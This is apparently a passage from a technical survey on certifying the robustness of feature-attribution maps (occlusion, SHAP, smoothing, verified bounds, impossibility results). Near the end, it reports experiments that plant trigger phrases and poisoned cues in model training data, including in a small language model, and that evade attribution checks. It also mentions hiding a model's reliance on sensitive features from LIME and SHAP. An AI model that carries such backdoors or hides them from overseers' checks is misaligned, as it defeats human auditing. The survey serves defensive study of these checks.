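The search found no experiment that certifies DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP. The smoothing theorem covers any attribution map after sparsification, including DeepLIFT's, but Anani and colleagues did not test it on DeepLIFT. *Verified SHAP* mentions DeepSHAP only as one way to estimate Shapley values. The interval bound would take little work to try on the small networks that Wicker and colleagues trained, which have no max-pooling. It would require changing one step of their backward pass and probably also their training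 penalty, so that the penalty narrows the multiplier intervals instead of the gradient intervals.

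## What has been proven for explanations that remove or select features?

A removal method scores a feature by what happens to the network's output when that feature is missing. Occlusion scores a patch by the drop in the class score when only that patch is hidden. RISE scores a patch by the average class score over the random masks that leave it visible. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all the sets of other features it could join. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many masked copies of the input and uses the coefficients as scores.

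All four build their scores from ordinary outputs of the network, so a certificate requires bounds only on those outputs. A ReLU's output is continuous even though its slope can jump, so the scores are continuous too. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections illustrates the difference. In this example, removing an input means setting it to 0, and the output is 0 when both inputs are removed.

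| Quantity | At (0.5, 0.8) | At (0.4, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both inputs | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Output with x₁ only | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Output with x₂ only | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Occlusion map | (0.7, 0.8) | (0.4, 1.0) |
| Shapley values | (1.1, 1.2) | (0.8, 1.4) |
| Gradient map | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

If each coordinate may change by 0.1, the three outputs lie between 1.9 and 2.7, between 1.2 and 1.8, and between 1.4 and 1.8. Combining the worst cases puts the Shapley value of x₁ between 0.65 and 1.55, which is wider than its true range of 0.8 to 1.45.

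The amount of computation depends on how many model outputs a method uses. Occlusion with 196 patches requires bounds on 197 outputs, which means solving 197 ordinary verification problems. RISE requires one verification problem for each of its thousands of masks, and the software has to reuse the same masks for every image. Exact Shapley values for 196 patches involve 2¹⁹⁶ outputs.

### How fast a removal map can change

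Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, avoid bounding the outputs one by one. They assume that the model has a known Lipschitz constant L, so that its output never changes by more than L times the Euclidean length of the input change. For a perturbed input x′, the map φ then satisfies

$$\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2 \;\le\; g\cdot h\cdot \lVert x-x'\rVert_2.$$

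The factor g depends on how the method removes features. It equals L if the method replaces them with a baseline or with values drawn at random from the data. The factor h depends on how the method turns outputs into scores. With d features, h is 2√d for occlusion and Shapley values and √d for RISE.

The factor of 2√d for occlusion and Shapley values arises because each score is the difference between two weighted averages of outputs. Each average can change by at most L times the input change, so a score can change by at most twice that, and d such scores together give 2√d. A RISE score is a single average, so its bound doesn't include the factor of 2. LIME has no fixed factor because its scores depend on the user's choice of weighting and regularisation.

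In the two-neuron network, the longest gradient is (3, 1), so L is √10, or 3.16. With d = 2, the constant is 2√2 × 3.16 = 8.94. The move from (0.5, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.9) has length 0.141, so the Shapley values can change by at most 1.26. They actually change by 0.36.

The slack grows with the number of features: h is 28 for 196 patches and 776 for the 150,528 values of a colour photograph. This growth is unnecessary for Banzhaf values, which are like Shapley values but give every set of other features equal weight. Lin and colleagues' theorem gives them h = 2√d too, but a separate lemma in the paper leads to a smaller constant. The lemma bounds the change in the map by the Euclidean length of the change in the list of all 2^d outputs, times a factor that is 2/2^{d/2} for Banzhaf values. Since no output changes by more than L‖x − x′‖, the list changes by at most 2^{d/2} times that. The powers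 of two cancel, leaving a constant of 2L for any number of features. For 196 patches, this is 14 times smaller than the theorem's constant.

The harder problem is computing L, which Jordan and Dimakis proved can be hard even to approximate. Lin and colleagues compute their full bound only for logistic regression on four synthetic features, where L is a quarter of the length of the coefficient vector. With the coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) that generated the labels, L is 1.48 and the constant for Shapley values is 5.9. The largest changes they measured were clearly below the bound, but their perturbations were random, and a deliberate attack might have come closer to it.

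A third way to remove features is to replace them with values that are plausible given the features that remain. This keeps the altered inputs realistic but weakens the guarantee, because a small change to the visible features can change which values are plausible for the rest. The factor g becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M bounds how fast the distribution of the missing features can change. If two of the four synthetic features have a correlation of 0.5, M is 0.58 and the constant rises from 5.9 to 10.5. At a correlation of 1 the constant is infinite, although the measured changes were only moderately larger than for the other two techniques.

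Lin and colleagues also prove that when the input stays fixed and the model changes, the map changes by at most h times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. So two networks that compute the same function get the same map, which DeepLIFT doesn't guarantee. But if removed features are replaced with a baseline or random values, the models also have to agree on unrealistic inputs for their maps to match. For example, if the first two features are always identical, models with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) give the same prediction for every real input. Replacing only one of those features can make the predictions differ, and the maps differ greatly. Attackers have used such differences on unrealistic inputs to hide a model's reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP.

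Lin and colleagues trained neural networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L. Stronger weight decay made the maps change less on wine-quality data, handwritten digits and two sets of photographs, but too much of it reduced accuracy on the larger photographs.

### Adding features to a selected set

Some researchers use "stability" to mean that a prediction made from only the top-ranked features stays the same when some of the hidden features are restored. This property doesn't involve perturbing the image. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a goldfish photograph. A vision transformer still predicts "goldfish" from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest, but predicts "axolotl" when one more patch is revealed.

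The two properties are independent. A method that selects the same patches for every image has a perfectly robust map, but the prediction can still change when other patches are added. In a photograph of two goldfish, showing either fish may be enough to fix the prediction whatever else is visible, but a tiny change to the image could switch the selection from one fish to the other.

Checking every possible addition is infeasible, since 48 hidden patches can return in 2⁴⁸ combinations. Xue and colleagues therefore average the classifier over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ and set it to zero otherwise. Suppose that one hidden feature returns. It affects the classifier only in the masks that keep it, which are a share λ of the total, and no class probability can change by more than 1 in those. The averaged probabilities therefore change by at most λ for each added feature.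 If the top two classes have averaged probabilities p_A and p_B on the selected features, the prediction is safe for up to

$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

added features. With λ = 1/8 and probabilities of 0.75 and 0.10, r is 2.6, so any two patches may return. The same formula, applied to the full image, gives the number of unselected features that can safely disappear.

The proof depends only on each feature's individual probability of being kept, so the features don't have to be kept or dropped independently. Xue and colleagues use this to derive all the masks from one shared random number, which leaves only 64 distinct masks. Running the classifier on all 64 gives the exact average, so the certificate is deterministic, unlike those from Gaussian noise. Adding Gaussian noise to a mask would also make hidden features partly visible.

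Since p_A − p_B can't exceed 1, r can't exceed 1/(2λ). That is two patches at λ = 1/4 and four at λ = 1/8, out of the 64 patches into which Xue and colleagues divided each ImageNet photograph. To guarantee the prediction for every possible addition to 16 selected patches, one guarantee would have to cover adding up to 24 patches to the selection, and the other removing up to 24 from the full image. This requires λ of at most 1/48, so the classifier would typically receive one or two patches at a time.

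Xue and colleagues retrained a vision transformer, a ResNet-50 and the language model RoBERTa on masked inputs, then tested them on 2,000 examples per dataset. Accuracy fell as λ fell, most sharply for the ResNet-50. When they searched 250 examples for added features that would change the prediction, it often held until about half the image had been added, far beyond the certified radius. SHAP tended to need the fewest selected features to reach a radius of 1 and plain gradients the most, but the differences were small, and Xue and colleagues don't consider them decisive.

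### What sampling gains and gives up

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the averaged classifier and certify the original one. They ask how often the prediction survives when up to r hidden features return at random, and call this share the stability rate. The image, the model and the selected features stay fixed. Their algorithm draws random additions, runs the model on each and counts how many leave the prediction unchanged. A standard inequality shows that

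$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples estimate the rate to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. They use 0.1 for both, which takes 150 samples, whatever the size of the model or the number of features.

The model keeps its original accuracy, and the guarantee remains informative when many features are added. Jin and colleagues report rates for adding up to 100 of the 196 patches in an ImageNet photograph, where multiplicative smoothing guarantees nothing at any useful λ. The rates also distinguish better between attribution methods. On the vision models, LIME and SHAP had the highest rates, followed by gradient-based methods and then random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart, and smoothing with λ = 1/8 could be competitive at small radii.

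In exchange, the guarantee no longer covers the worst case. Jin and colleagues also offer a sampling certificate for "hard" stability, meaning that no addition changes the prediction, but their theorem shows only that a random addition is unlikely to change it. Suppose that 49 patches are selected and exactly one of the other 147 changes the prediction when added back alone. Of the 148 possible additions of at most one patch (including adding none), one is harmful, and 150 random draws miss it more than a third of the time. An attacker would choose that patch. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

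The rate can also mislead at large radii, because the algorithm gives every possible addition the same chance and there are far more large additions than small ones. With 147 hidden patches and r = 5, about 96% of the draws add exactly five patches. With r = 100, nearly all add between 55 and 92, so a high rate there gives almost no information about adding three.

Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often improved the measured stability rates with little loss of accuracy. They explain this with a theorem that smoothing multiplies the distance between a lower bound on the rate and 1 by λ, so a bound of 0.6 becomes 0.8 at λ = 0.5. The theorem assumes that smoothing doesn't change the model's margin, its distance from changing its prediction, but smoothing can shrink the margin too. If each visible feature adds a fixed amount to the gap between two classes,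 smoothing multiplies that gap by λ, and the predictions and the stability rate don't change. The experiments are therefore better evidence for mild smoothing than the theorem is.

### Building the map from verified bounds

*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) uses a verifier to produce the attribution map itself. Its method, EVA, scores a group of pixels by how much an attacker would lose if those pixels were off limits. EVA first lets every pixel vary within a radius and computes an upper limit on how far a rival class could get ahead of the predicted one. It then repeats the calculation with the group held at its original values, and the drop in the limit is the group's score.

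The calculation is guaranteed to cover the entire set of perturbations, whereas occlusion, RISE and LIME only sample theirs. This guarantee doesn't limit how much the map changes when the image changes. It also doesn't make the scores exact, because each score is the difference between two upper bounds, and a loose verifier can distort either bound.

In the two-neuron network with a rival logit of 1.5 and a radius of 0.1, the logit can fall to 1.9 if neither input is fixed, to 2.2 if x₁ is fixed and to 2.0 if x₂ is fixed. The exact scores are therefore 0.3 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. Interval bound propagation gives lower limits of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.0, so both inputs score 0.2 and can no longer be ranked.

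Fel and colleagues found the same dependence on MNIST. They measured how fast the class score falls as the highest-scoring cells are replaced, on a scale where lower is better. EVA scored 0.148 with plain intervals and 0.089 with the tightest combination of bounds. SmoothGrad, the best of the other methods they tested there, scored 0.185. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, they estimated the limits at the second-to-last layer from random samples and used the verifier only from there on. This gives up the guarantee, since sampling can miss the extremes, and it still took about a minute per image. EVA had the best score there on one measure but not on the others.

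### Models that make the proof easy

A sufficient explanation is a set of features that settles the prediction: as long as they keep their values, the others can vary within a radius and the prediction can't change. Finding the smallest such set in an ordinary network can take a number of verifier runs that grows exponentially with the number of features. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that one restricted kind of network avoids this. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

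$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

The features never interact, so the largest possible drop in the model's output is the sum of the largest drops each feature can cause. Suppose the output is 1.0 above the decision threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Fixing only the first leaves a possible drop of 1.1, which could change the decision. Fixing the first two leaves a possible drop of 0.5, so these two form a smallest sufficient explanation.

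The usual algorithm for general networks goes through the features in some order and frees each one if the prediction stays safe. If it starts with the first feature, it can free only that one. It returns the other three and cannot drop any of them, although two features would have been enough.

Bassan and colleagues' algorithm first runs a verifier on each small network, in parallel, until the limits on the possible drops are tight enough to rank the features. A binary search along the ranking then finds the smallest set, using a number of further verifier runs that grows logarithmically with the number of features. The researchers also show why users shouldn't rely on plots of the individual functions, the normal way to read such a model. On a credit dataset, one feature appeared to determine the outcome on its own, but small changes to either of two others could flip it.

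These models also allow a simple certificate for the attribution map. Because they have no interactions between features, occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with the same baseline x′ all give feature i the score f_i(x_i) − f_i(x′_i). A verifier only has to find the highest and lowest values of each one-input network within the radius. If those values are exact, the limits on the map are exact too, because every combination of scores within them is reachable. Bassan and colleagues don't state this result, but it follows from the form of the model. The model can't represent any effect that depends on two features together, which rules it out for ordinary image classification.

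### Selecting parts of the network

The selected features can also be parts of the network, such as the channels or connections that make up a circuit. Researchers usually find a circuit by running a search algorithm on a set of examples, and adding or removing a few examples can change the result. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network fixed and certifies the circuit against changes to that set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead keeps the circuit fixed and varies the input. It uses exact verifiers, which limit it to small models.

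The method is the one that Fischer and colleagues used for pixels, with random deletion in place of Gaussian noise. The algorithm deletes each example with probability p, searches for a circuit on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. The runs vote on each component as the noisy copies did on each pixel, with the same kind of threshold τ. The certificate covers any combination of up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

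insertions, deletions and substitutions of examples. For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1, so the guarantee covers one edit to a set of 50 photographs.

Like the theorem for pixels, this theorem is stronger than its proof supports. The proof guarantees that a certified component keeps its majority of the votes, but not that it stays certified. At these settings, one edit could lower a component's share of the votes from 96% to 56%, so the certified circuit could shrink.

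For the language model GPT-2 Small, the radius reaches 59 edits, with p = 0.99 and τ = 0.95. Anani and colleagues describe training sets of 100 prompts. Deleting each prompt with probability 0.99 leaves one prompt on average and none in about 37% of runs. No component could receive 95% of the votes unless the search also selected it in most of the empty runs. Redrawing the empty samples would avoid this, but it would change the probabilities used in the formula for r.

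Certified circuits were smaller than uncertified ones and often more accurate. On ImageNet with a ResNet-101, they kept 34% of the channels and classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 70% and 83% for the uncertified circuits. On three language tasks, they matched the uncertified circuits' perfect accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections. The image accuracies are less impressive than they look because Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always predicted its own class would score 100%. This probably also helps explain why the circuits scored 94% on a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, on which the full network scored 7%.

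## Does a certificate show that the explanation is correct?

No, because an attribution method that returns the same map for every image qualifies for any robustness certificate at any radius, even though its map contains no information about the network. Real methods can come close to this. Anani and colleagues certified nearly every pixel of the final-layer gradient maps, but those maps located objects no better than chance.

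A certificate only compares a method's maps with one another, so it can't show whether the scores describe what the network uses. Bounds on a gradient map are a partial exception, because they also describe how the output changes with the input. In the two-neuron network at a radius of 0.1, the derivative in x₁ lies between 1 and 3, so raising x₁ slightly anywhere in that region provably raises the logit. Certified scores from Integrated Gradients or SHAP don't guarantee this.

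### One score for two opposite behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) studies methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Together, the two properties require the score of any feature that acts alone to equal its function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline (or its average, if the baseline is a set of examples).

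The models f(z) = z and f(z) = min(3z, 1 − z) both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 0.5 at an input of 0.5, so both get a score of 0.5. But raising the input slightly from 0.5 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A robustness certificate doesn't distinguish them either, because if the input changes by up to 0.1, the score provably stays between 0.4 and 0.6 for both models. The plain gradient does distinguish them, since it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

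Bilodeau and colleagues' general theorem concerns a user who looks only at a feature's score and must decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour, over all models that have it, and sensitivity is the corresponding chance for the second. They prove that specificity and sensitivity can't add up to more than 1, the same total a coin flip achieves.

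The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the interval of interest around the input, and that the class of possible models includes functions that show either behaviour inside the interval and continue outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of modest size meet the second condition. The proof works by adjusting the function outside the interval to give the score any desired value. The steep rise near zero in the second model above is an example of such an adjustment.

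Networks trained in practice might be less extreme than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered the models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the signs of the score and the derivative disagree at least a quarter of the time. This holds if the baseline's average is zero, a condition missing from the printed proposition. If n = 2 and the baseline is the single point 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

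Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether each method's attributions could show if raising a feature raises the output, and if the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near guessing. However, the image tests used single pixels, while people read a heatmap by region.

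Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient always answers the sensitivity question correctly in a small enough neighbourhood. Their proposition requires one neighbourhood size to work for every model, which is too strong, because a function can be flat at the input and start to rise just beyond it. The claim is true if there is a known limit on how fast the gradient can change. A certificate for the gradient map gives a similar guarantee because it bounds the gradient over a region of stated size.

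They recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly. For ten pixels where a watermark appears, they calculate that about 20,000 model evaluations would detect a dependence on the watermark over 90% of the time without false alarms, assuming that the output changes no faster than the input. On a small network, a verifier could answer the same question by bounding how much those pixels can change the output.

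A search found no direct rebuttal of the theorem as of December 2026. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) come closest to a reply in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They trace the negative result to very general assumptions and object to the axioms themselves. They show that completeness, combined with the requirement that a feature with no effect scores 0, forces the one-feature score above. They keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version with two features, each feature's score is the average output over all values of the other. With a single feature, the score is the output, so the two models above still tie at 0.5. Dropping completeness therefore doesn't by itself tell a user which way the output will move.

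### When the correct explanation has to jump

A score that changes continuously can fail when the correct answer changes abruptly. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies recourse, which means telling people how to change their input to get a better decision. Suppose a system accepts applicants when x² is at least 1, and each applicant can change x by at most 1. An applicant at 0.1 can reach 1 but not −1, so the score should be positive. An applicant at −0.1 can reach only −1, so the score should be negative. A continuous score must therefore be zero at x = 0, where it gives no direction even though both directions work.

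Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for any way of measuring benefit from the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both continuous and useful in this sense. SmoothGrad is provably continuous, so it can't be useful in this sense on such models. Their result concerns all inputs at once and doesn't rule out certificates for individual inputs. At x = 0.5, for example, the correct direction stays the same for any change to the input smaller than 0.5. They also suggest returning several explanations where more than one is valid.

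Smoothing can suppress a jump in an explanation that reflects a real change in the network. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust explanations without smoothing. For other models, combining the model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but these may be less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

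The two-neuron network is an extreme example of this trade-off. Averaging its gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives the following maps at the original input, (0.5, 0.8), and the attacked input, (0.4, 0.9).

| σ | Map at the original input | Map at the attacked input | Distance between the two maps | Distance of the first map from (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0 |
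| 0.1 | (2.63, 1.19) | (1.65, 1.67) | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| 1 | (1.90, 1.12) | (1.80, 1.19) | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| 10 | (1.54, 0.57) | (1.54, 0.58) | 0.01 | 1.52 |

As the noise increases, the map approaches (1.5, 0.5) at every input, so in the limit it no longer depends on the input. The smoothed map can be far from the original gradient without being wrong, because it is the exact gradient of the smoothed network and correctly describes the network's average behaviour around the input. The error is to read it as an explanation of the original network. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) introduces the "explanation gap" to measure this mismatch.

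Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, found the same tension for a different kind of stability, which is how little a map changes when the network is trained on different data. As σ grows, their bound on this instability shrinks, while their bound on the distance from the original map grows in proportion to σ. Upper bounds alone can't establish a trade-off, but their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support it. They suggest that debugging a misclassification calls for fidelity to the particular network, while using maps to discover patterns in the data calls for stability.

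### Certifying predictions and explanations together

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that certifying a model's predictions does not certify its explanations. Two models can be identical except that one gives a large weight to a feature that is always zero in the test data. Their predictions agree on all of that data, so accuracy, calibration and every other check on predictions give the same result. If the feature is nonzero in use, the model with the large weight can fail. In their simulation, its accuracy fell to 0.41, compared with 0.82 for the other model.

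A gradient map reveals the hidden weight, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline doesn't, because it multiplies the average gradient by a feature value of zero. Shakhovska and colleagues found a related problem when they planted a trigger phrase in the training data of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The attack succeeded almost every time, but Integrated Gradients maps on clean texts showed no sign of it. Their theorem shows that a check has to look inside the model, and the experiment shows that even this may not be enough.

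They propose a three-tier method for certifying stability. It uses exact formulas for additive models and tree ensembles, smooths the explanation map for deep networks, and computes proven limits on how fast the output can change for small substitute models. Their main approach instead uses conformal prediction, which turns measurements on held-out examples into a statistical limit. With 99 held-out examples, for instance, the limit can be set at the 90th-smallest instability value, and a new example's instability will stay within it with at least 90% probability.

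This guarantee is much weaker than a robustness certificate. It holds on average over examples, and only if the new examples are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning their order carries no information, or the shift between them has a known limit. An attacker who picks the input breaks that condition. The instability value is also computed from sampled neighbours, which may not include the worst one.

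Shakhovska and colleagues ran experiments on 30,066 Telegram messages about the war in Ukraine and 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, with models that predicted which posts would spread or attract votes. They measured "fidelity" as the similarity between a model's overall list of feature weights and a reference list from the same kind of model. This is another form of stability, so the score could be perfect even if the reference model relied on a spurious feature.

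On the Telegram data, prediction coverage (how often a set of likely answers contains the true one) fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 in May, while the explanation measure worsened when training data were scarce. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that neither check can replace the other. But the explanation measure depends only on a model trained on January data, so later changes in the messages could not have affected it.

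Their poisoning test is more informative. They planted a rare cue in training messages, which raised the attacker's success rate from 28% to 88% while accuracy on matched data improved from 0.73 to 0.89. The distance from the reference list rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below their limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would still have passed the check.

### Stable under which method, and against what?

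Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show that a stability result for one attribution method need not carry over to another. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. They scored each pair of maps from 0 to 1 by how much the highlighted regions overlapped.

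| Network | Layer-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

They describe this as a complete reversal, but only the top two networks swap places. ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods. The test also differs from a robustness certificate because it changes the network rather than the image. Fine-tuning may change which evidence a network uses, so a high overlap doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is good.

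Retraining raises a further problem when two features carry nearly the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each trained model, stable across retraining and free of ties. Their proof, which they checked in the proof assistant Lean, rests on the fact that equally good models can rank the two features in opposite orders. Each of those models could have a valid robustness certificate for its own ranking. (Caraker and colleagues describe Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both. By "complete" they themselves mean that the ranking orders every pair of features.)

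### What a certificate is still good for

Robustness matters most when someone may have tampered with the input. An attacker can manipulate the explanation by choosing which of many nearby inputs the user sees explained, even if the method is correct, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' trailer-truck example. A certificate rules out this attack within its radius. Failure to certify an explanation can also be informative, since the explanation may depend on details too small for a person to see.

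Instability can also be evidence against a method. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study methods such as LIME and SHAP, whose scores vary between runs because they use random samples. They prove that a method whose scores converge to the true importances reaches the maximum on their stability measure. If two runs on the same model and input give clearly different rankings, at least one of them is wrong. Stability doesn't show that a method is correct, though, because a method that always returned the same wrong ranking would also be perfectly stable.

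A certificate is more useful when paired with a test of correctness. In a deletion test, the user removes the highest-ranked features and measures how far the output falls. In the two-neuron network, the gradient map ranks x₁ first for every input change of up to 0.05. Across that range, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the logit by 3x₁ − x₂, which is always at least 0.5. Proving this drop requires bounds only on the network's ordinary outputs.

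The deletion test can also contradict the map. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the logit by x₂. For every input change of up to 0.01, this drop is larger than the drop from removing x₁, even though the map provably ranks x₁ first. The gradient measures the effect of small changes to a feature, not of removing it, so the user has to decide which effect matters before choosing a method to certify.

For larger networks the guarantees have to be statistical. Shakhovska and colleagues propose measuring correctness with deletion tests and comparisons with experts' annotations, and putting conformal limits on the results. They combine these with the limits on stability and prediction by dividing the allowed error among the three. If the total is 10%, the limits might get 4%, 3% and 3%, and all three hold together with at least 90% probability.

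Localisation tests can use the smoothed certificates directly, as Anani and colleagues' test did. If 80% of the pixels certified as important lie on the correct object, an attacker within the radius can't make any of them unimportant, though other pixels may become important. The test requires knowing where the correct object is, so it can validate a method on labelled images but can't confirm the map for a new image.
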